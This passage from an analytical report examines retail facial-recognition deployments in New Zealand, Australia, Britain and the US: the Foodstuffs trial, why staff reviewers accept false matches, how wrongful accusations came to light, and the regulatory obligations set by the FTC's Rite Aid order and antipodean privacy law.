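The finding applied only to the trial. Before Foodstuffs made face matching permanent or extended it, Webster wanted the company to update its written procedures and settings to match what stores actually did, and to keep reviewing whether the technology was justified. He also expected it to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and staff responses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the official summary, warns that the software lacked training data for the New Zealand population,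 so nobody could be fully confident about its effect on Māori and Pacific people. Simpson Grierson notes that the vendor had trained it on similar groups in Australia, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Webster's Māori Reference Panel opposed any use of face matching in supermarkets because supermarkets are an essential service.

Sagen argues that the trial was unlawful, for two main reasons. The Act requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to ensure that information is accurate before using it, and Foodstuffs began using the system without checking for poor watchlist images. Foodstuffs also had to show that no less intrusive measure would work, which Sagen thinks it could not do once the comparison with other stores failed.

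The argument about images is strong, and Sagen quotes the inquiry as saying that Foodstuffs should have checked them first. But the law requires reasonable steps, and a regulator could decide that double checks and prompt corrections were enough overall. The argument about necessity is harder to answer, because a weak comparison leaves real doubt about how much face matching adds beyond, for example, another guard at the door. Foodstuffs replies that guards and better store layouts do not identify repeat offenders before they act again. Bunnings succeeded with a similar argument, and in both cases much depends on whether the problem is repeat offending or violence in general.

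Sagen also questions whether Webster's office could judge the trial impartially after proposing it and advising on its design. The concern has some merit, but the office's early involvement is probably why the safeguards and counts exist, and without them Sagen could not have found the 104 unclear records.

### How use has spread since the trial

The trial stores kept using face matching while they waited for the results, and the company has since added more stores. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition* page lists 24 of the original 25 stores and seven new ones. It omits New World Westend in Rotorua without explanation.

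The August 2026 assessment describes tighter rules. The threshold is now 93%, and two employees must check that a person qualifies for the watchlist and that the image is good enough. After each alert, the system emails the details, but not the face image or template, to the company's head office, and the company keeps this record for three years. These records should let the company count recognised errors across all stores without storing customers' faces, if staff fill in the outcome. The company has published new estimates of the harm it prevented, but no count of misidentifications since the trial appears to be public.

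Foodstuffs South Island tested software from the same vendor in three Christchurch stores from October 2025 to January 2026 and reports "zero false positives". B2B News' *Foodstuffs expands facial recognition rollout to fourth Christchurch supermarket* (2026) gives 531 confirmed matches. That is 177 per store in about four months, compared with 48 per store in seven months in the North Island, so it would be remarkable if there were no false alerts. The company may be using "false positive" to mean only a wrong match that staff acted on. The total number of alerts would help to settle this, because confirmed matches exclude the false alerts that staff rejected.

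The South Island company has also dropped one of the safeguards that Webster relied on. It plans to share watchlist entries between stores in a region, or across the whole South Island for people involved in physical abuse or incidents with weapons. Its reason is that it has identified 206 repeat offenders who moved between stores. But longer lists tend to produce more false alerts, so the North Island results are weak evidence of how accurate a shared list would be.

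Other retailers have followed. Bunnings extended face matching to another 32 North Island stores in May 2026, according to B2B News' *Bunnings rolls out facial recognition across North Island stores* (2026). News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that Woolworths has begun a two-store trial, which is subject to a new privacy code for biometric data. Woolworths first tested systems from four suppliers in a support office, away from customers. An office test can be used to compare algorithms and check whether alerts reach staff, but it cannot show how many shoppers in Takanini or Mount Roskill will resemble somebody on the local watchlist.

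## Why did checks by staff fail to catch wrong matches?

In all these systems, an employee had to look at the match before anyone confronted the customer. These checks stopped some errors at Bunnings and, according to the FTC, at Rite Aid. But staff also accepted wrong matches, apparently including the one that got Te Ani Solomon thrown out of a supermarket in Rotorua. Experiments suggest many people would have made the same mistake, although the shops also added to the problem.

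### Why strangers are hard to tell apart

People recognise friends and relatives easily but are much worse with strangers, though they tend to assume they are equally good at both. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate at 10% to 30%, depending on the test, when deciding whether two images show the same unfamiliar person.

Face-matching software makes the task harder because of how it selects people. A guard who compares a photo with everyone walking in will mostly see people who look nothing like it. The software filters those people out, so the innocent visitors who set off alerts are mainly those who most resemble somebody on the watchlist. (False alerts caused by very poor images can be an exception.)

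White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real Australian passport photos to test how well people check an algorithm's suggested matches. They showed 36 students photos, each with eight candidates that an algorithm had picked from over a million others. The students had to find the same person or say that the person was absent, and half the lists contained the person. For adult faces, the students were wrong 55% of the time, compared with about 30% in an older experiment where people, not software, had chosen the candidates.

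Some of the difference arose because the passport photos of the same person were taken up to ten years apart. But ageing can't explain why the students also did badly on lists that did not contain the person. White and colleagues concluded that searching a huge database finds closer lookalikes. The study's error rates don't apply directly to shops, where staff responding to an alert usually compare one pair of faces rather than choose among eight.

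*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to what shop staff do. In the study, 801 untrained volunteers judged single pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial algorithms had scored as very similar. Volunteers wrongly accepted about 9% of the different-person pairs that would pass a fairly loose threshold, and 21% of those that cleared a much stricter one.

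Retailers still have good reason to use the strict threshold, because it makes customers much safer even though staff catch a smaller share of the false matches that remain. Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one cuts the software's false matches from 1,000 per million comparisons to 10. If reviewers accept 9% of the 1,000 and 21% of the 10, the number that get past both the software and the reviewers falls from about 90 to about 2.

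The volunteers in this experiment saw only sharp frontal portraits and had no time limit. Shop staff often have poorer images and limited time. It is less certain how much poor images reduce accuracy. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) points out that few researchers have systematically studied how low resolution affects human recognition.

### Can staff learn to do it?

Practice alone doesn't seem to help. White and colleagues also tested 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work. The officers scored 48%, the same as untrained people, and those with more years in the job did no better than newer ones.

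Seven specialist facial examiners from the same passport office scored 69%. Other tests also favour specialists. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which students had an average error rate above 30%, while professional groups had one below 10%. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) found that examiners also beat untrained people when one of the two faces was masked.

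It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from training. The passport office had no formal test for choosing examiners, but people who were good at the job may have been more likely to stay in it. Natural ability ranges from barely better than guessing to near perfect. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%. Training courses have a mixed record, though teaching novices to compare particular facial features has improved their accuracy.

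A retailer would therefore probably gain more from testing its staff and choosing those who are best at matching faces than from giving everyone a short course. Choosing the best is easier if a small team reviews all alerts, as at Bunnings, than if every store needs a reviewer on each shift.

### How an alert changes what people see

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. It differs from being bad at comparing faces, because someone with automation bias might have rejected the same match if the machine had not suggested it.

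Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the difference. They gave 376 volunteers pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels were assigned without regard to the truth. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers called them the same:

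- 19% of the time with no label
- 25% of the time with the label "same"
- 17% of the time with the label "different"

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before accepting a match.

The "same" label had a real but fairly small effect. It raised the share of wrong pairs that people accepted from 19% to 25%, so about three-quarters of those errors came from the ordinary difficulty of comparing faces. A label from another person had the same effect as one from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. An employee who hears a colleague say "that's him" may therefore be just as biased as one who reads an alert.

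*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports larger effects. In the study, 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether each pair matched. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92% of the time, and could change their answer. The system raised their overall accuracy from 65% to 79%, but on the pairs it got wrong, accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% from its starting level. On those pairs, people who had been guessing were the most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They did so 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had been certain.

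In the experiment, time pressure made participants rely on the system more, but it did not clearly make them accept more of its mistakes. The system made only six mistakes, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. Participants also could no longer see the faces when the system's answer appeared, whereas a shop employee can look again.

A watchlist alert also comes with an accusation against the person, which may matter more than a confidence score. In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 148 people compared a robber's photo with three lookalikes, all presumably innocent and each given a random background. Over half the participants picked somebody. Of those, 51% picked the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the man said to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and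 23% the man with a military record. In a second task with other faces, random confidence scores made people rate a face as more similar but did not affect whom they picked.

Showing staff the similarity score, which Rite Aid's alerts generally omitted, might be less useful than it sounds. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found that similarity ratings made people more certain but no better at rejecting wrong verdicts. However, in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw only "match" or "no match" were more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw the score. A score might still help decide which alerts to send to a better reviewer, since the wrong verdicts in Kokje and colleagues' experiments mostly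 had scores close to the software's cut-off.

Most of these participants were volunteers with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like their real work, and the survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to check properly. Shop staff do have something at stake, but it may encourage them to accept the system's matches. An employee who ignores a correct alert may have to explain a theft, while a customer who is wrongly ejected often leaves without complaining.

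### Which causes fit the cases?

Staff may accept a wrong match because they lack the skill, information, time or authority to reject it. Automation bias may also contribute, but it is easy to blame for any error that staff accept, and this can distract from simpler explanations.

| Possible cause | Facts from the cases | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little skill | Rite Aid allegedly never taught staff to compare faces | Testing and selecting reviewers |
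| Too little information | Many Rite Aid entries allegedly had poor images and no name; shops using Facewatch cannot see another shop's witness statement | Better images and access to the evidence |
| Too little time | No published account gives the time staff had for a comparison | Recording how long reviews take |
| Too little authority | Rite Aid allegedly kept entries active after staff had repeatedly reported bad matches | Letting a rejection suspend the entry |
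| Automation bias | Rite Aid staff allegedly called the police on a Black woman over an entry they described as "a white lady with blonde hair" | Recording a judgement before seeing the system's verdict |

The last case is hard to blame on a lack of skill, because almost anyone could have told those two people apart. Employees must have either trusted the alert over their own eyes or not looked properly at the pictures. Employees who don't look properly need a procedure that makes them answer a question about the faces, while those who look but defer to the software may need to answer before they see its result.

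Time pressure is a plausible cause, since a visitor can reach the shelves within seconds, but the number of alerts can't have been the problem at Rite Aid if each store received only one or two a day. Masks may also have weakened the checks in 2020. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people rely more on the algorithm when faces are covered.

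In Rotorua, Solomon showed staff her identification, so they had evidence against the match before they made her leave. It isn't public whether they disbelieved the identification or thought they had no power to change the decision. Warren Rajah's case in London is different because the software had not matched him to anyone. Staff may have expected to find an offender in the shop.

The watchlist entries for Byron Long and Danielle Horan were false, so better face comparison would not have helped them. To protect them, a reviewer would have needed permission to doubt another employee's report.

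### How much does a second reviewer help?

An obvious remedy is to have two people check each match, as Foodstuffs North Island did. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of false alerts and that staff approach a customer only if both accept. If the two judge independently, the share of false alerts that gets through is

0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

Now suppose that the second reviewer simply copies the first one's acceptance half the time, and judges independently the other half. Once the first has wrongly accepted an alert, the chance that the second does too is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 65%, so the share that gets through is

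0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5%

Out of 100 false alerts, one reviewer would let through 30, two independent reviewers would let through 9, and two who partly copy each other would let through about 20, so copying removes about half the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Two employees who look at the same phone and talk it over would probably let through closer to 20 than to 9, especially if one manages the other.

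Even if two reviewers never communicated, they would both accept more than 9% of false alerts if they found the same faces difficult. Suppose half the false alerts are easier to reject and half are harder, and each reviewer accepts 10% of the easier ones and 50% of the harder ones. Each reviewer still accepts 30% on average, but the two accept the same alert in 1% of the easier cases and 25% of the harder ones, which averages 13%. Both reviewers also know that the software has raised an alert, so they start with the same bias.

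Adding a second reviewer also means that more correct alerts are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 20% of correct alerts and both must accept, only 64% of correct alerts are accepted. A retailer worried about violence might reasonably require two reviewers to agree before ejecting someone, but only one before watching them.

### What makes review work better

The best-supported change is to collect independent judgements. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the software's scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, documenting any later change, and having a second person check without knowing the first one's answer. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) supports this, since participants did better when they saw no verdict than when they saw a wrong one. But Hua and colleagues' participants answered before they saw the verdict, and many still abandoned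 correct answers afterwards. To benefit from a first judgement, a shop should probably treat an initial "different people" as a rejection unless someone can give a specific reason to overrule it.

Shop staff also know that the software has matched every pair they check, because only matches trigger an alert. Mixing in test cases with known answers would make the alert a weaker clue. White and colleagues suggested adding known matches to measure passport officers' errors, and Stewart and Kukucka suggested adding faces of people known to be innocent. In a shop, the most useful tests would be pairs of lookalikes who are certainly different people, because accepting such a pair is the mistake that harms customers. These tests should go to a reviewer away from the shop floor, so that nobody confronts a customer over a test.

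Reviewers also need images clear enough to compare. If a watchlist photo is too blurred for a person to reject a match, it doesn't justify approaching someone, and the retailer should remove the entry or replace the photo. The software also affects reviewers' errors. Edakoth and colleagues tested four algorithms of similar accuracy and found that reviewers accepted false matches nearly twice as often with the worst algorithm as with the best. A retailer could run a similar test before buying.

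Staff need a real option to reject a match. At a minimum, "not sure" should mean that nobody approaches the customer, and rejecting a match should require no more justification than accepting one. A rejection should also do more than dismiss the alert, since an entry that several shops reject needs checking.

Finally, staff need to find out whether their decisions were right. White and colleagues cite evidence that feedback improves face matching, and its absence may be one reason why the passport officers' years of practice didn't help. Shops rarely give staff this feedback. An employee who ejects a customer usually sees an angry person leave, whether or not the match was correct. Shops could give immediate feedback with test cases, and could also tell staff the result of each complaint.

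Nobody appears to have tested these measures together in a working shop, so their combined effect is a guess.

### How many errors does review remove?

Human review is still far better than none. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers rejected about 80% of even the hardest false matches. The hypothetical shop in the first section gets 4 correct and 10 false alerts a day. If its staff rejected 79% of the false alerts, about 2 would remain. But the volunteers also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person, and at that rate the shop would keep between 2 and 3 of its correct alerts. The share of approaches that are to the right person would rise from 29% to about 56%, so nearly half of the people approached would still be innocent.

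A shop employee who can only veto alerts can make the system miss more thieves, but cannot add to the software's wrong matches. The check can therefore only help an innocent customer, provided that staff approach the person in the alert and the retailer doesn't use the check to justify lowering the match threshold. Some researchers consider people the less reliable part of the process, because people working with a system usually score lower than the system alone. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the assisted participants scored 79% and the system 92%. But this comparison counts a missed thief and a wrongly accused customer as equal errors, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more wrong accusations.

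Staff in the New Zealand trial may have caught false alerts at a much higher rate than in the laboratory. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and the nine known mistaken approaches were the only failures, staff caught about 98% of false alerts. The trial's records are not enough to confirm either assumption, and both raise the estimate.

To get a reliable figure, a retailer would have to recheck alerts that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. Suppose that staff accept 600 of 1,000 alerts and reject 400. The retailer draws 100 at random from each group and gives them to trained examiners who do not know what staff decided. The examiners find that 10 of the accepted alerts and 90 of the rejected ones were false. Scaled up, that makes 60 false alerts accepted and 360 rejected, so

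share of false alerts removed = 360 ÷ (360 + 60) ≈ 86%

In the same sample, staff also rejected about 40 of the 580 correct alerts, or 7%. None of the retailers in these cases appears to have published such a figure. The examiners would make some mistakes too, so they should check customers' identities where they can.

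## How did the wrongful accusations come to light?

The wrongful accusations came to light mostly through journalists, campaigners and the accused shoppers. The clearest exception is Foodstuffs North Island, which had planned to count its mistakes and had a regulator watching.

### Who found the problem, and how long it took

Rite Aid had used face matching for almost eight years when Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020. The story started with insiders. *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition* (Roush, 2020) quotes Reuters correspondent Jeffrey Dastin as saying that sources described one vendor's links to China and problems with another supplier's system. Reuters journalists then visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020, looking for the cameras and interviewing employees (Reuters, 2020). It took months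 of these visits to establish which stores in the two cities had the system. Reuters also had internal documents and more than 40 sources, according to IPS News. Detailed counts of false alerts came only with the FTC's complaint in December 2023, eleven years after Rite Aid began using face matching.

In Australia, the consumer organisation CHOICE read the privacy policies of 25 leading retailers and asked them whether they used face matching. Bunnings confirmed that it did, while Kmart and the appliance chain The Good Guys didn't reply, CHOICE reports. CHOICE published its findings in June 2022, two years after the first Kmart store started using face matching and about three and a half years after Bunnings began. The regulator had opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart by 12 July, according to an update to CHOICE's *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology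 in stores* (2022), and both companies paused their systems that month. The findings against them did not come until 2024 and 2025.

Asking companies and reading their policies can reveal that they use face matching, but not how often they accuse the wrong person. In its letter to the regulator, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys’ use of facial recognition technology* (2022), CHOICE asked for an investigation under the privacy principles on openness, collection and notice, but did not cite the principle on accuracy. The omission may partly explain why neither Australian case produced an error rate, though the regulator was free to look further.

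No single exposé brought the wrongful accusations to light in Britain. In July 2022, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about "secret watch-lists with no due process" at Southern Co-op supermarkets (Fortune, 2022). The BBC covered individual victims in May 2024. Big Brother Watch's *Victims of facial recognition misidentification* (2024) reports that one of them, a 19-year-old, was searched and thrown out by Home Bargains staff, then barred from shops across the country that used Facewatch. Since then, cases have mostly emerged one at a time, when a shopper contacted a reporter or Big Brother Watch. The group's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025) says over 35 people had contacted it, and its later figure of 21 covers the year to May 2026. Both figures depend on how many people had heard of the group.

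| What came to light | Who found it | What the deployer's own monitoring contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid's use of face matching | Reuters, with help from insiders | Nothing reported |
| Rite Aid's false alerts | The FTC | Staff logged some bad matches, but the company allegedly did not review them regularly |
| Kmart's and Bunnings' use of face matching | CHOICE | Nothing reported, though Bunnings answered when asked |
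| The false entry for Byron Long at B&M | Long, through a data request | Nothing reported |
| The ejections of Warren Rajah and Matt Arnold at Sainsbury's | The two shoppers | An investigation after each complaint |
| Mistaken approaches at Foodstuffs North Island | The company, its evaluator and the regulator | A planned count |

The table is somewhat unfair to the retailers. Journalists don't write about bad entries that a company finds and deletes itself, so the public record will always overrepresent errors found by outsiders. Bunnings' former security chief, for example, testified that he reviewed false alerts daily. But regulators examined Rite Aid's and Kmart's internal practices, and both companies had good reason to produce evidence of good monitoring if they had it. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not regularly monitor accuracy, and Kmart had no process for handling complaints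 about face matching during most of its trial of the technology.

### What kept the errors out of sight

Many customers didn't know that the shops used face matching. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid did not tell customers about its system and told employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. Rite Aid told Reuters that signs informed customers, but Reuters disputed this for more than a third of the stores it visited that had the system, according to Ubergizmo (2020). Kmart's staff guide also told employees to keep quiet. The Squiz's *Watched while you shop* (2022) reports that in CHOICE's survey of about 1,000 Australian households, 76% did not know that retailers were using the technology.

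Retailers have a reason to keep face-matching software secret, since thieves may adapt to it. But a customer who doesn't know about the software will complain about a rude guard. The store manager may then speak to the guard, and nobody checks the watchlist.

British shops using Facewatch put up signs, and some staff mention the system when they confront people. The difficulty for shoppers there is finding out who made the mistake. Sainsbury's staff sent Rajah to Facewatch, which told him its system had played no part and sent him back to Sainsbury's, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software*. Facewatch's answer may well be accurate, but it did not help Rajah find out why staff had picked him.

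Other shoppers had to supply personal data before they could learn what they were accused of. Sports Direct managers accused a woman of theft because of an entry about a pair of shoes stolen the year before. In *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026), Big Brother Watch objected that she had to hand over "even more personal data just to be told the accusation".

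In several recent cases the cause is still unknown. TechRadar's *Shaking from head to toe*, published in October 2026, describes a woman who had to leave a Budgens shop after being accused of stealing "loads of meat" the previous week, although she and her husband had not been there for months. The cause could be a false alert, a bad watchlist entry or a guard's mistake. Tech Times UK's *I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop* (2026) mentions another woman whom staff stopped after the system identified people walking in behind her, which sounds like Rajah's case. At a meeting in the House of Commons that month, MP Allison Gardner asked whether one of the incidents was a glitch in the algorithm, an honest mistake by a shop worker or something else. Without knowing the cause, a retailer can't tell whether to change the threshold, the watchlist or the instructions to staff.

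According to the FTC, customers' complaints helped alert Rite Aid that untrained employees were using the system, but the company allegedly did not improve its training.

Sainsbury's did more after Rajah's ejection. It apologised and provided extra training, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. About six months later, staff at another branch ejected Arnold, and the company again blamed human error. Two incidents in different stores don't prove that the training failed, but an investigation that stops at "human error" doesn't explain why the employee picked the wrong person.

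The retailers also measured success in ways that gave nobody a reason to look for errors. The FTC quotes Rite Aid's aim to "drive and keep persons of interest out" of its stores. Kmart counted prevented refunds, and Sainsbury's counted offenders who stayed away. By any of these standards, turning away an innocent customer could count as a success. Even a security manager acting in good faith gains nothing by investigating whether the people turned away were guilty, and may make the programme look worse by doing so.

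### Why few complaints do not prove few errors

After a newspaper raised the cases of three wrongly accused shoppers, Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, called the errors "extremely rare" among more than 500,000 alerts a year. Even the most favourable reading of Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy figure implies at least 100 wrong alerts a year, although staff may have caught most of those before approaching anyone. Three cases in 500,000 alerts is one in about 167,000, but that rate counts only the cases the newspaper had raised.

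An invented example shows how much can disappear between an error and a complaint file. Suppose that a retailer wrongly stops 1,000 people. Of these, 60% learn that face matching was involved, 30% of those complain, and the retailer records half of the complaints as match errors:

- 1,000 × 0.60 = 600 people know about the face matching
- 600 × 0.30 = 180 complain
- 180 × 0.50 = 90 complaints are on file as match errors

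The file contains 9% of the wrongful stops. If the system sent 100,000 alerts in that time, the retailer would calculate from its file that 0.09% of alerts led to a wrongful stop, although the true rate would be 1%.

These percentages are made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. If only 20% of the people learned about the face matching, 10% of those complained and the retailer recorded a quarter of the complaints correctly, 1,000 wrongful stops would leave 5 complaints on file. A retailer with 90 complaints could have had 1,000 wrongful stops or 18,000, depending on which percentages are used.

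Complaint counts can also overstate face-matching errors, because some people who complain did steal something and others were stopped by a guard who had received no alert. So a retailer can't estimate its errors simply by multiplying its complaints by eleven.

### Could errors simply have been rare?

Mistakes may have been rare at some retailers. Bunnings had only a few hundred people on its watchlist and a small team checking alerts, so it may have had few complaints because it made few mistakes. False alerts were common at Rite Aid, where employees recorded thousands of them in about eight months, but the number of people wrongly stopped is unknown. It is also unknown whether mistakes were rare at Kmart.

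The New Zealand trial suggests how errors can look rare to everyone involved and still add up. The 25 stores had nine known mistaken approaches over seven months, or about one per store every 19 months. A store manager who sees one mistake in a year and a half will reasonably consider it a fluke, but at the same rate a chain of 200 stores would have about ten a month.

To tell whether errors are rare or just poorly detected, a retailer needs a way to find them that doesn't depend on complaints. It could recheck a random sample of the alerts that staff acted on, including the till record or footage behind the watchlist entry, and then see how many of the people wrongly stopped had complained. If 2 out of 20 had, the complaint rate would be about 10%, so 90 complaints would suggest about 900 wrongful stops. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere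 from about 1% to 30%. If the recheck found hardly any wrongful stops in a large sample, the retailer would have good evidence that errors were rare.

Counting the watchlist entries removed as false would also help, as would testing how complaints are handled. A retailer could have volunteers complain in a shop, by phone and to the vendor, then count how many complaints reach the people who run the system.

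### What a usable complaint channel needs

Each loss in the invented example needs a different fix. To fix the first, staff who stop someone because of an alert should say so and hand over a slip with the store, date, time and a reference number. The customer then doesn't have to work out whether software played a part or which company to contact.

Complaining should also be easier than it was for Rajah, who had to send Facewatch a picture of his passport. The retailer can find most alerts from the store and time alone, so it could start investigating at once and ask for proof of identity only before it discloses personal data. There is good reason to keep that check, because a company that tells anyone who asks what an entry contains may reveal an accusation against somebody else, and thieves could use the complaints process to find out whether they are listed.

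A complaint must also stop evidence from being deleted. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days, but British law normally gives an organisation a month to answer a data request, so a shopper who waits for the answer before complaining may find that the alert has gone. Someone outside the store should save both images, the watchlist entry, the evidence behind it and the employee's account. They should then record whether the problem was a false entry, a wrong match, an approach to the wrong customer or too harsh a response. "Unknown" should be an option, because otherwise doubtful cases will probably be recorded as human error.

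New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner gives an example in which a correction request reveals the cause of a face-matching error. Software at a restricted site keeps rejecting an employee who is allowed in. The employee asks the company to correct the data, and the company finds that the original photo was of poor quality, deletes the old template and makes a new one. This employee knows which system is at fault and deals with a single company that wants the problem solved. A shopper at a supermarket door has neither advantage, so the retailer has to do more of the work of finding the cause.

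The results should go to whoever can change watchlist entries, thresholds and instructions in all stores, and to someone senior who isn't judged on thefts prevented. The vendor needs them too, because the same watchlist entry may be triggering alerts in other retailers' shops. When an error is confirmed, the retailer should look for other people stopped because of that entry, although it will often have no way to contact them.

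A better complaints channel will make the figures look worse at first. In the invented example, if everyone who was stopped learned about the face matching and the retailer recorded every complaint correctly, the number on file would rise from 90 to 300 with no additional errors. Senior managers who don't expect this may conclude that the system has deteriorated or that the new complaints procedure was a mistake.

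## What must a deployer do under the orders, codes and laws?

The most detailed rules for retail face matching are in the FTC's order against Rite Aid, but they bind only that company, which no longer has any shops. Retailers elsewhere must follow general privacy laws and, in New Zealand, a code written for biometric data. The EU also has an AI law, but its relevant parts do not apply yet. Regulators have also published non-binding guidance, but a retailer that ignored it would struggle to show that it had taken the "reasonable steps" many of these laws require.

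### What the FTC ordered Rite Aid to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or online, whether directly or through another company. The FTC issued it on 5 March 2024, so the ban runs until about March 2029. The order as a whole lasts 20 years.

Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the customer photos and videos it had used for face matching, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. An order covering only the images would have let a company keep software it had improved with them. Rite Aid also had to tell vendors and other third parties that had received the material to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. Whether they did so does not appear to be public.

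After the ban, Rite Aid could use face matching again only with a monitoring programme in place. The ban does not cover other biometric surveillance, such as recognising people by voice or gait, but the same condition applied to it from the start. A system isn't exempt just because an employee checks its results.

The programme starts with a written risk assessment, which Rite Aid would have to complete before using a system, then repeat and give to its board every year. The assessment would have to cover what could happen to a customer after a wrong match, how the vendor trained the software, who lives near the chosen stores, and whether customers can avoid the system without losing access to the store.

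Rite Aid would also have to test the system before using it and every year after that, in conditions like those in its stores and taking account of what employees do. It would have to measure the error rate by checking results against other evidence, such as identity documents, and determine whether the rate differs between groups of customers. Rite Aid could use a person's face in a test only if that person had agreed.

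That could make testing expensive. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent visitors set off an alert, a retailer would need about 3,000 different volunteers to pass the cameras without a single false alert. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of that size would produce no false alerts only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

The order would separately require Rite Aid to have a reasonable basis for each enrolment, review the watchlist at least monthly, and remove any image that fell below its quality standards or had produced two or more wrong alerts. Staff had marked up to about 30 alerts from the Bronx entry as bad matches, so a monthly review would probably have removed it after a few hundred alerts instead of letting it produce more than 1,000. The removal rule is crude because it ignores how many alerts were right. A good image with 3 errors in 100 alerts would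 also have to be removed, though Rite Aid could replace it with a better one.

For each alert, Rite Aid would have to document any decision about whether it was wrong and any action employees took. On a strict reading, the word "any" leaves a gap, because an employee who never decides whether a match was right has no decision to document. Employees would also need yearly training in judging matches, including how automation bias can affect them.

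Rite Aid would have to give customers far more information than it did before. It would have to notify people when it enrolled them, explain why, say how long it would keep the data, and give them a copy of the image on request. If an alert led it to take action that could harm someone, it would have to give that person a separate notice. Both duties have exceptions for safety and for incidents that make notice impossible. The second exception probably covers many thefts by people whose names the store never learns. Rite Aid would have to acknowledge a complaint within 7 days and tell the customer within another 30 days whether the alert was wrong.

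The order bars Rite Aid from using a system unless the company has sound scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate. Rite Aid must also stop using the system if it has reason to believe that wrong alerts risk causing substantial harm and changes to the programme do not deal with the risk in time.

### What became of the order when Rite Aid collapsed

Rite Aid never used face matching under the new rules. It filed for bankruptcy for the second time in May 2025, and Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* that its last 89 stores had closed by early October. The ban therefore applied for about 19 months while Rite Aid was still operating.

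The order also covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", so it matters who took over the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS now runs 63 former Rite Aid and Bartell Drugs stores in Idaho, Oregon and Washington, and has taken over prescription files from 626 pharmacies. Buying part of a bankrupt competitor does not automatically make a company its legal successor, and nothing public suggests that the FTC treats CVS as one. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced an end to the order. It still lists the case as pending, but this is weak evidence that the order remains in force, since a court approved the settlement in 2024.

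For other American retailers, the order only indicates what the FTC might consider reasonable. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes a description of the order as "a baseline" for industry. The general federal ban on unfair business practices does bind these retailers, but the FTC would have to bring a new case to enforce it against any of them.

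### Australia and New Zealand

In Australia, the Privacy Act sets the binding rules. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), published on 29 July, explains how the regulator interprets them after the tribunal's ruling on Bunnings. A retailer that scans people without consent must show that it reasonably believes the scanning is necessary, and the OAIC expects a documented risk assessment before the scanning starts.

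The guidance also covers accuracy, which the Bunnings and Kmart cases did not. The Act requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and the OAIC says deployers must have a way to check what proportion of the system's results are right. It suggests running a trial, testing regularly, keeping the watchlist accurate and having a person verify matches, but it does not set a maximum error rate. The OAIC also suggests that, after a match, a retailer may only need to keep the CCTV footage and a record of the match, not the biometric data. The footage and record would preserve some evidence of mistakes.

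From 10 December 2026, Australian companies must also disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The OAIC mentions loss of access to essential goods or premises as a factor, so a pharmacy that ejects people because of alerts may well have to comply. But customers won't learn from a privacy policy why staff stopped them.

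Australian law is still developing. The finding against Kmart is not final because, according to the OAIC, the tribunal is reviewing it, with hearings due in early 2027. The review may also have delayed the destruction of Kmart's records.

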